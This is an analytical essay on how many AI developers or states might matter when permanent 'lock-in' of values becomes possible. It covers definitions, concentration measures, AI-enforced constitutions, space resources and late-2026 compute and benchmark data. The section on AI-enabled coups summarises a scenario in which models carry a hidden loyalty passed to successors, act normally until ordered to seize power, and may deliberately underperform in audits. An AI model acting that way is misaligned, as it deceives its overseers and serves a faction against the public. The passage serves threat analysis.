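# How many AI developers will matter when permanent outcomes become possible

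## What lock-in, decisive advantage and concentration mean

A small number of organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most are companies, and their governments could become much more involved in their work. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that far more advanced AI could let those who control it keep a society's values or institutions unchanged for an extremely long time, perhaps millions of years. If they are right, it matters a good deal how many organisations have such AI when this first becomes possible. There might be only one, because a company has moved far ahead of its rivals or a government has merged them. There might be a handful, as there are at the front of the field today. Or the knowledge might have spread so widely that dozens of companies and states gain this ability at about the same time.

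People who forecast how many AI developers will matter often misunderstand each other because they define the question differently. They differ on whether to count companies or governments, and on whether the relevant moment is when a single actor could take over the world or when nobody could undo what has already happened.

### Lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine what becomes feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes still has any serious probability afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition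 of lock-in he knows.

MacAskill also gives an example in which someone builds a superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend, and either the United States or China could then become the dominant world power. An American victory would be a lock-in event if far fewer futures were likely after it than before, even though the American system of government might still change beyond recognition over the following centuries.

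Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about what they call global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Lock-in must last at least millions of years to meet their definition, but it need not last forever. They include a case that ends after a billion years, when an alien civilisation arrives.

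Lock-in can happen without a ruler. Human extinction is one example. Another is a future in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again. In that case, the number of independent actors is large and growing when the outcome becomes fixed, so the definition of lock-in should not assume a single winner.

Toby Ord had already described lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it requires specifying who has which options. A dictator who could abolish the regime tomorrow but never will leaves change possible in one sense, yet MacAskill regards such cases as central examples of lock-in. A definition based on probability covers them easily. But Finnveden and colleagues admit that their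 definition treats a rash decision to impose someone's current best guess in the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument. It also sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "much smaller" set, so lock-in comes in degrees and two careful people can date the same event differently.

They also remark that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. It would survive rebellion, invasion and the deaths of its leaders, and only those people could change it. The long-run future then depends on what those people want and how many of them there are.

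### Who might hold the power, and how fast it might arrive

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or close to the highest capability that exists at the time. "Close to" is vague, so lawmakers who need a more precise definition have based it on computing power. California's SB 53 (2025) applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in its 2025 analysis *SB 53* that legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet objections. Such a change can alter the official number of large developers even when the industry stays the same. The statute also directs a state agency to review the definitions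 every year so that they keep up with the technology. As training runs grow, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may be far less capable than the best.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced two terms for the extreme case in which one actor prevails. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers reward one another for keeping it. A singleton may contain many people and groups pursuing quite different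 aims, as a liberal state does.

The number of developers can therefore differ from the number of final decision-makers. Ten developers in five countries could be part of one singleton if their governments signed a treaty and had the means to enforce it. A single developer could also be the only one with the best models while several nuclear-armed states were still able to resist it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His claim is compatible with there being many developers when lasting control first becomes possible, because the singleton could form later.

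Bostrom's other term, decisive strategic advantage, means enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. A singleton is one possible outcome of having that capacity, but an actor could decline to use it, and a singleton could also form by agreement without anyone ever having had the advantage.

Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, used historical cases to debate how large a decisive advantage would have to be. One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. The first reader also proposed the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union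 had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. Grace found it plausible that the bomb could have given the United States domination, but pointed out that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside the bomb project could have done the same. Similarly, an AI company may hold the decisive technology while only the state around it has the army, territory and industry to turn it into domination. The question of how many developers will matter therefore includes whether to count companies or countries.

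Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Later writers have used these words more loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a "soft" takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that is one to ten years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition. Two people who both expect a gradual takeoff may therefore be decades apart. A six-month lead matters little in a takeoff of thirty years, but in a takeoff of one week the leader finishes before the follower has begun. Bostrom's argument that the frontrunner might end up alone starts from this comparison between the size of the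 lead and the length of the takeoff.

### Four ways to measure concentration

Concentration is how few actors hold most of some capacity. The simplest measure is the number of developers above a chosen threshold, but the choice of threshold can determine whether an industry appears to be opening up rapidly or hardly changing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) shows this with a forecast of models rather than developers. It starts from estimates that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by April 2025, and it forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. It also uses a threshold that moves with the frontier, counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median forecast is then flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year.

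The moving threshold seems the better guide to who could lock something in, because what an actor can impose on others depends on what those others have. The fixed threshold is still useful because, if some absolute level of ability were enough to do something irreversible, everyone above it would matter, including developers well behind the leader.

A count also treats a giant and a straggler alike, which is the reason for looking at shares. Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of some capacity. Square each share and add the squares:

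0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One divided by the index is the effective number of developers, here 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3, which means the field is as concentrated as one with 3.3 developers of equal size. Four equal developers would give an effective number of 4. If one held 97 per cent and three held 1 per cent each, there would still be four developers, but the effective number would be about 1.06. If a government merged the two largest developers in the original example, the count would fall from four to three, while the effective number would fall from 3.3 to about 1.9.

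The largest developer's share is enough to set limits on the effective number of developers. If that share is 40 per cent, the effective number cannot be below 2.5 (one divided by the share) or above 6.25 (one divided by its square), however the others divide the rest. But shares of revenue, users and computing power can each give a different effective number for the same companies in the same year, and a high share of revenue may be weak evidence that a company has the strongest unreleased model.

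Shares also don't always show who is ahead. Four developers might have equal revenue even though one has a model that the others will need a year to match. The lead over the next developer is a separate measure, and it can be expressed in time or in capability. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability lead is how much more capable the leader is at the same moment. The two move together only while the pace of progress is steady. If the best models gain 10 points a year on some scale, a follower six months behind is 5 points behind. If both developers then speed up to 100 points a year and the clock-time lead stays at six months, the capability lead grows tenfold, to 50 points.

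The last measure concerns the inputs developers cannot do without, chiefly compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs the models), along with the chips, electricity and skilled people behind it. If ten developers rent all their compute from two cloud companies subject to the same government, either company could cut off its customers, and the government could order both to do so. Whether the right count is ten, two or one depends on whether the companies or the government would use that power when permanent outcomes become possible.

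Inputs also limit how many developers can be at the top at once. Kumar and Manning estimate this limit from the share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest run. If that share is 50 per cent, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it is 5 per cent, at most twenty can. In the database they used, GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the compute behind the models released in 2020, and Minerva took 15 per cent in 2022, so the limit rose from two to six. I would be wary of inferring a trend from two points, and the limit doesn't show how many companies actually trained a model at that scale.

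### How many, and whether they are the same ones

The answer matters to anyone who hopes to affect the long-run future by influencing today's developers. Outsiders can press a company to adopt a charter, a safety policy or a set of values for its models, but this will affect what is locked in only if that company, or a successor it has shaped, is among those making the decisions at the time. MacAskill argues that the values of whoever first gains power during the transition to AGI could shape civilisation from then on, because AI systems and people with greatly extended lives might hold power indefinitely. If so, influencing the right developers matters a great deal, and good work on a developer that drops out of the race may achieve little.

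Discussions of concentration tend to merge the question of how many developers there will be with the question of whether they will be the same ones as today. Suppose there are four frontier developers today. If only one of them survives and no new ones enter, a developer picked at random today has a 25 per cent chance of being the one that decides, but the survivor has no rival developer to share the decision with. If the field grows to twenty and all four are still in it, they make up only a fifth of the field. If there are four developers later but all of them are new, the number is the same, but today's developers have lost their influence unless something of theirs passed to the new ones.

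A forecast of how many developers there will be limits how many of today's developers can survive, but it doesn't identify them. It can also be unclear whether a later developer is the same as an earlier one. If a state takes over a company, the staff and the models may stay where they were while the power to decide moves to someone whom nobody outside had thought to influence. If a company fails and its researchers found another, the name disappears, but much of what shaped their work may survive.

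## Which moment counts, and how many actors it can involve

The number of actors who will matter depends on which date we choose. A government might entrench itself this decade in a way its successors never undo, well before any AI can guard a constitution. Or most of what matters might remain undecided until people divide up the resources of space, when today's AI companies may no longer exist. Writers on lock-in describe several such moments, and different actors would hold power at each.

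### Short terms of power that grow longer

The earliest candidate moment could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to make forty very likely, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine lengthens life expectancy faster than they age.

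Longer and longer terms do not by themselves make power permanent. Suppose the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, but the chance of losing power during a term stays at 10 per cent. Seventeen terms cover about 1.3 million years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^17, or about 17 per cent. That chance falls towards zero as the terms continue. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent.

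MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives the general condition. If h(t) is the rate at which a regime risks losing power at time t, the probability that it lasts until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

This probability stays above some positive number for ever only if the total risk over all time is finite. Roughly, h(t) has to fall faster than 1/t. A constant 10 per cent risk each time t doubles means that h(t) falls only as fast as 1/t, so the probability eventually approaches zero.

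MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, and that the American Founding Fathers may even have done so. Their constitution has kept some liberal values alive for about two and a half centuries, and those values could last indefinitely if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on them. On this view, the actors who count are those who can hold power for the next decade or so and use it to secure the decades after, including governments that train no AI. But nobody can identify these actors yet, because who counts depends on later events. The Founding Fathers, for example, count only if the United States wins.

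In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect that stability could build up gradually. A dominant group could first secure a few decades of stability, learn to build more reliable AI during that time, and decide later which values to lock in, so lock-in might have no precise date. Even leaders who don't want to rule for ever could start the process, because AI could cause so much upheaval in a single year that they would need far more stable institutions just to keep their power, or stay alive, for a normal lifetime.

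### A constitution that AI enforces

AGI would let rulers preserve their instructions together with a workforce that carries them out. Finnveden and colleagues work through what this would take.

The founders would first store their goals in a form that can handle cases they never foresaw. The Bible's writers left only a text, so nobody can ask them about a modern technology. An AI system could instead discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, until it understood how they would judge new ones. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, the founders could preserve their own minds. Their goals might be as narrow as a ban on certain weapons or as broad as keeping civilisation's decisions democratic.

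Next they would make copies. Computers can compare digital copies and correct any that differ. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular bit wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and adding more copies reduces the error rate exponentially. Repetition also protects calculations. Repeating steps often enough to hold the overall error rate constant turns a computation of w steps into one of roughly w × log(w) steps, which is manageable even when w is enormous. If the copies are stored far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack can destroy them all.

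Even if the original AI system is stored perfectly, a copy that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its aims. The operators could therefore start a fresh copy of the original whenever an important case arose, tell it what it needed to know, and ask for its judgment. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The operators could consult many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, to guard against a misleading briefing. They could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, reset working systems to a tested state, simulate crises to see how the systems respond, and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

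If some arguments unsettle the systems every time, the operators could keep the systems away from those arguments or, in the extreme case, halt all progress in philosophy. This could preserve values that would not survive reflection.

The last step is enforcement. Loyal AI systems would run the army, the police and the essential parts of the economy, so no strike or mutiny could bring the regime down. If the regime already dominated the world, it could assign each person an AI that watched them continuously. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded a human brain in computing power. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A regime could afford this only if computing became much cheaper. Finnveden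 and colleagues expect that to happen, because the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade and AGI could speed up the fall. They think AGI could also make the world far richer.

They doubt that a dominant regime would need anything so extreme. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could threaten it or leaving for parts of space it did not yet control. It would have to suppress ideas only in special cases, for instance if certain arguments could corrupt its AI. They are least sure about cyberattacks, since one successful hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system. Human-level AI seems sufficient to them, and a regime without rivals could use slow and wasteful methods to make sure its AI was loyal.

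Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and about defence against outsiders solid. They are less certain that AI systems can be made and kept loyal, because they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a regime could stay stable on Earth for millions of years by stopping all change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These judgements concern what people could build if they tried, and give little evidence about whether anyone will.

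The economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change, and software stops working properly over time. Hanson is right about immortality, but Finnveden and colleagues also rely on the ability to return to an exact earlier copy and use it to check the later ones, which no firm or nation has ever had. The objection is stronger against the checking process itself, which nobody has tried on AI systems that must govern a changing world.

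MacAskill points out that a single country could adopt an AI-enforced constitution within its borders, without a world government. The constitution would last if the country later came to dominate or could keep its share of global power. Several countries could therefore reach this stage separately. Such constitutions might also become possible only some time after the first AGI, because AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop. Other developers would have that time to catch up, so the first to build AGI might not be the only one that matters when a lasting constitution becomes feasible.

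### Dominance by one power

A country or alliance that dominates the world no longer faces pressure from rivals, which is an important cause of change. MacAskill expects such dominance if AI sets off an intelligence explosion, even if no very small group ends up in control. Dominance and lock-in are still separate events, because a world dictator could give up power or spend a long time considering what to do with it. MacAskill thinks extensive reflection is less likely under a dictator, who need never listen to an opposing argument. He also expects the lasting effects to be particularly bad, because people who win such positions are more likely than average to be narcissistic, sadistic or psychopathic.

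There could be a single decider at this moment, or several if the dominant actor is an alliance. In an interview Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor building it. The members might have to agree before they could make any outcome permanent, so their voting rules could matter as much as the number of AI developers in their territory.

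MacAskill has proposed that humanity take a long period of safe reflection before it makes irreversible choices, and has suggested limits on how far one nation can outgrow the others. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to enforce such limits might itself freeze the world's values, and faster than open competition would. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem. He calls it the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. A body that enforced such limits would also be one of the actors to count, even if it had never trained a model.

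### Control of the resources of space

Almost all usable resources lie outside the Solar System, so whoever allocates them could decide more than any earlier ruler did. The opportunity might come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill cites estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and the machines to start a new industrial base.

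A struggle for the Sun's energy might decide the long-term future before competition between the stars begins. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates control of Earth, of the Solar System and of the galaxy. Its author guesses that events on Earth will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future, competition within the Solar System about 30 per cent, and competition between the stars almost none. The contest in the Solar System would be over a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels in orbit around the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids to make panels, and the panels would power more mining. In the author's model, the first mover's panels cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival starting then would need about $40 billion to catch up.

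That calculation assumes that the rival's own industry does not grow in the meantime. One commenter replied that anyone with self-replicating machines would also race to expand on Earth, and that no capable faction would wait a year to begin. Another suspected that growth on Earth alone could give one actor a decisive advantage before space mattered. A third doubted that anyone could hide a project larger than the Apollo programme. The author admits that the construction times are personal opinion, so the 70 and 30 per cent are best read as rough guesses about which stage deserves attention.

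The actors who control access to space today are not simply the leading AI developers. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), the rocket company SpaceX accounts for nearly 80 per cent of all payload sent into space and 94 per cent of American launches. Researchers at Forethought have discussed whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of the world's launch capacity to about 99 per cent, and whether the United States could then shut its rivals out of space. Those rivals might respond by jamming or hacking spacecraft, or by striking launch sites. If access to orbit determined who took the Solar System's resources, only one actor might matter, even if many countries had equally good AI.

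The number of actors that matter would also depend heavily on the rule for dividing the stars. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are most powerful when settlement starts would take nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest groups, and a negotiated division would give a say to governments without rockets or frontier AI. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests pressing for an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty clearly prohibits seizing resources. He also favours temporary agreements. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began with interim terms and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

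### Lock-in with several winners

Two rival countries could make an outcome permanent before either wins the AI race, by binding themselves to a treaty that AI enforces. They would agree on its terms and then build it into every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides. Each would need to verify that the other had done so, which MacAskill thinks possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Both sides could gain by avoiding war and economic conflict. Finnveden and colleagues add that such a treaty could solve an old problem of diplomacy, in which neither side can trust the other to keep its promises once the balance of power shifts.

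This mechanism could involve more than two parties, but verification gets harder as the number grows. If every party inspects every other, two parties need two sets of inspections and ten parties need ninety. A shared inspectorate would reduce the burden, though every party would have to trust it. The parties would be states, or whoever commands the armed forces. A developer would count only if it were one of these parties, or if the states could not verify the treaty without its help.

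Several powers could also last without any treaty if defence became much easier than attack, a condition international relations scholars call defence dominance. Weapons that only destroy can create it. Nuclear weapons do so because even a much stronger country hesitates to invade one that can retaliate with them. Past periods of defence dominance ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. If such a period lasted until no major technologies were left to invent, conquest might end for good, and each power could keep whatever it held at that point.

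MacAskill thinks that defenders of star systems will more likely than not have the advantage. An attacker would have to send its forces across many light years, probably in full view, towards targets that could have moved by the time they arrived. The defender could also surround its system with dust, which causes violent explosions when it hits anything travelling close to the speed of light. *3 stages of competition* guesses that a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. But it expects attackers to have the advantage while settlers are still arriving and have built no defences. A few years' lead could therefore strongly affect who gets each system but matter very little afterwards.

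Secure borders alone would not lock in anyone's values, as MacAskill notes, because people could still change their minds and ideas could still spread between territories. Each power would also need some way to fix values at home, such as an AI-enforced constitution. With both, ten powers could each make their own share of the future permanent without having to defeat any of the others.

### How much might be settled this century

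MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and "expected" means that the estimate is an average over the ways the century could go. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, for example, the variance is 2,500. If events this century leave a well-informed observer about 79 per cent confident of one outcome, with a 21 per cent chance of the other, the variance falls by a third, to about 1,667.

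The same figure would also fit a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed and a two-in-three chance that nothing does. So the estimate is not a probability of lock-in, and it does not include a date. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He presents the number as his own view and does not derive it from a model.

Holden Karnofsky is more hesitant in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). After writing a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history, he picked out lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the case. He asks why past rulers who wanted to keep things the same forever failed. They died, new generations replaced old ones, they could not monitor everything that happened in their societies, and natural disasters disrupted their plans. Technology could weaken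 all of these causes of change. Competition between societies might survive, because even a government with complete control at home can still face an attack from abroad.

The historical evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so longer lives would do little to prolong a regime that could not also prevent coups and revolts.

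If competition does last, Karnofsky sees two ways in which nobody would decide the outcome. Relentless rivalry might fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, a predictable future produced by selection rather than chosen by any group. Or people might deliberately protect diversity and keep the future open, though those who set up the protections would then have made the most lasting decision available. He also notes that an open society can choose lock-in at any time, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to end the choice for good. If the risk of this were 0.1 per cent a year and never fell, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. A society that understood the danger could work to lower that risk.

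### Who decides inside a developer

A count of companies treats each one as a single actor. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that power inside a developer could become concentrated in a few people, or in one. Even dictators currently rely on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need anyone's consent.

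In one scenario, a chief executive prepares to seize power without any other human knowing. The company first replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow the executive's instructions. The executive tells those systems to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty, which that generation passes on to the one after. Eventually the company sells models to the armed forces, and they behave normally until the executive orders them to seize power. The models might not have to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out of the way. An executive with sole access to the best AI might also hack military systems that other companies supplied, or secretly build new weapons.

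Parts of this scenario remain uncertain. When it was written, hiding a loyalty in a major model took a great deal of skilled human work, and the deceptions that researchers had trained into models were easy to discover. Detection may improve along with concealment. But outside auditors may have much weaker AI than the company they are checking, and a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately perform badly in tests to hide what it could do.

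Davidson and colleagues think the danger is significantly higher when one project has no close competitor, but still serious with several similar companies. Competitors can check one another only if their capabilities are close, and even if their public products were roughly equal, one executive could be running a more capable system in private. Government officials could also take control by commanding military AI directly or by demanding special access to a developer's systems. A successful coup would decide the future of one state, and would decide the world's future only if that state dominated the others or later came to.

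Five developers, each controlled solely by its chief executive, would have five deciders. A single developer could have more than five if its engineers, its board and several public bodies each had to approve the most dangerous uses of its models. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that would spread control more widely. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, and armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier and prevent any individual from commanding enough of it to stage a coup.

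| Candidate moment | What it requires | Who would count |
|---|---|---|
| Power becomes self-extending | Leaders who can hold power for a decade or so and use it to cut the risk of losing it later | Governments and other entrenched groups, including some that train no AI |
| AI can enforce a constitution | Loyal AI of about human level, secure copies, continual checking, and control of armed force | Each state or group that controls its own territory |
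| AI can enforce a treaty | The conditions for a constitution, plus a way to verify the other side's military and police AI | All parties to the treaty, and any developer they need to verify it |
| One power dominates the world | Military and economic superiority that nobody can contest | One state, the members of one alliance, or whoever controls them |
| Someone controls the Sun's energy | Self-replicating industry in space and a lead that rivals cannot close | Launch companies, space-mining companies and the states behind them |
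| People divide up the star systems | Fast spacecraft, and defences that hold once settlers have built them | The first settlers, the richest bidders or the negotiating governments, depending on the rule |
| Insiders capture a developer or its state | AI that obeys a few people, a hidden loyalty, or sole access to the strongest models | A few executives, officials or officers, possibly one person |

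## How concentrated frontier AI is now, and how stable its leaders have been

In late November 2026 the three companies with the strongest publicly available AI models were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Five companies owned most of the world's AI chips, and Google was the only one of the three among them. Each of the three leaders has held first place at some point since early 2024, while several companies that were close behind in 2023 have dropped far back.

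### The best models in November 2026

Two composite scores are useful for comparing developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, merges results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, relaunched its Intelligence Index on 27 October, and the new version combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

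Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in mid-November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' page on Fable 5.2 lists its score as 65. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on its predecessor, which has 57 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so it scored about 62. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 according to a Google slide described on software developer Simon Willison's blog. The three companies' best models were therefore within four points of one another.

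A four-point gap is small compared with the effect of spending more per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. A developer with a slightly weaker model but much more computing power could get better work from its model than a rival with a slightly stronger one.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into time. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. That is a lead of about seven weeks. In November, Epoch's newsletter put Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, a lead of about four months. Fable 5.2 held that lead for roughly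 a week, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out with about the same score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes those two models as the top of the index.

GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in one of these publications and 169 in the other, probably because Epoch re-estimates its scores as test results come in. Gaps of two or three points are too small to show which company is ahead.

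Which developer leads also depends on the task. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On the nine tests in the Intelligence Index at its October relaunch, Anthropic's models led four and OpenAI's led two, while Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led one each. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks, which covers fields such as chip design, biology and AI research, but calls it bad at software engineering. If AI research turns out to be the ability that matters most, the most relevant ranking may be one that few people look at now.

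Ordinary users give yet another order. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. For the week of 16 to 22 November, Google's models took the top three places, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The scores were 1,527 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1,503 for Fable 5.2. By the usual formula for such ratings, a gap of 24 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 per cent of the time:

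1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53

That is close to even odds. The votes measure what people like, which matters for revenue, but they are weak evidence about who could do something irreversible. Meta illustrates the difference between popularity and capability. In November, Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of Muse Wonder only 44 points, 21 behind Fable 5.2.

### Who owns the computing power

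Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the common unit. Chinese companies' combined share had fallen to just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

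No register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. It infers how many chips the main suppliers have sold from their earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, then divides those chips among buyers using company disclosures and reports of large orders. To add up different kinds of chip, it converts them to H100 equivalents based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The result is theoretical capacity, and some of the chips were probably not yet installed.

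### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from Elon Musk's xAI, another competitor and now part of SpaceX. Google and Meta, by contrast, each own a huge stock of chips but give only part of it to their frontier AI laboratories.

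In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of all AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most capacity probably used less than half between them. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems.

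Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with estimates for each of the five. The last column below divides each central estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's reference figure for the capacity operating at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
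| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the world total. This agrees with the earlier judgement of "probably under half", but it assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five used about 51 per cent of them.

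Use is spread fairly evenly within the group, with an effective number of about 4.5 out of a possible 5. OpenAI may not have been first, because the range for Google DeepMind extends well above OpenAI's.

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed how much power its computers draw, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the number of chips from the power they use. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt runs the equivalent of about 1,210 H100s. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a short delay. It also allows a 10 per cent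 chance that OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overheads, which would mean the company has fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate.

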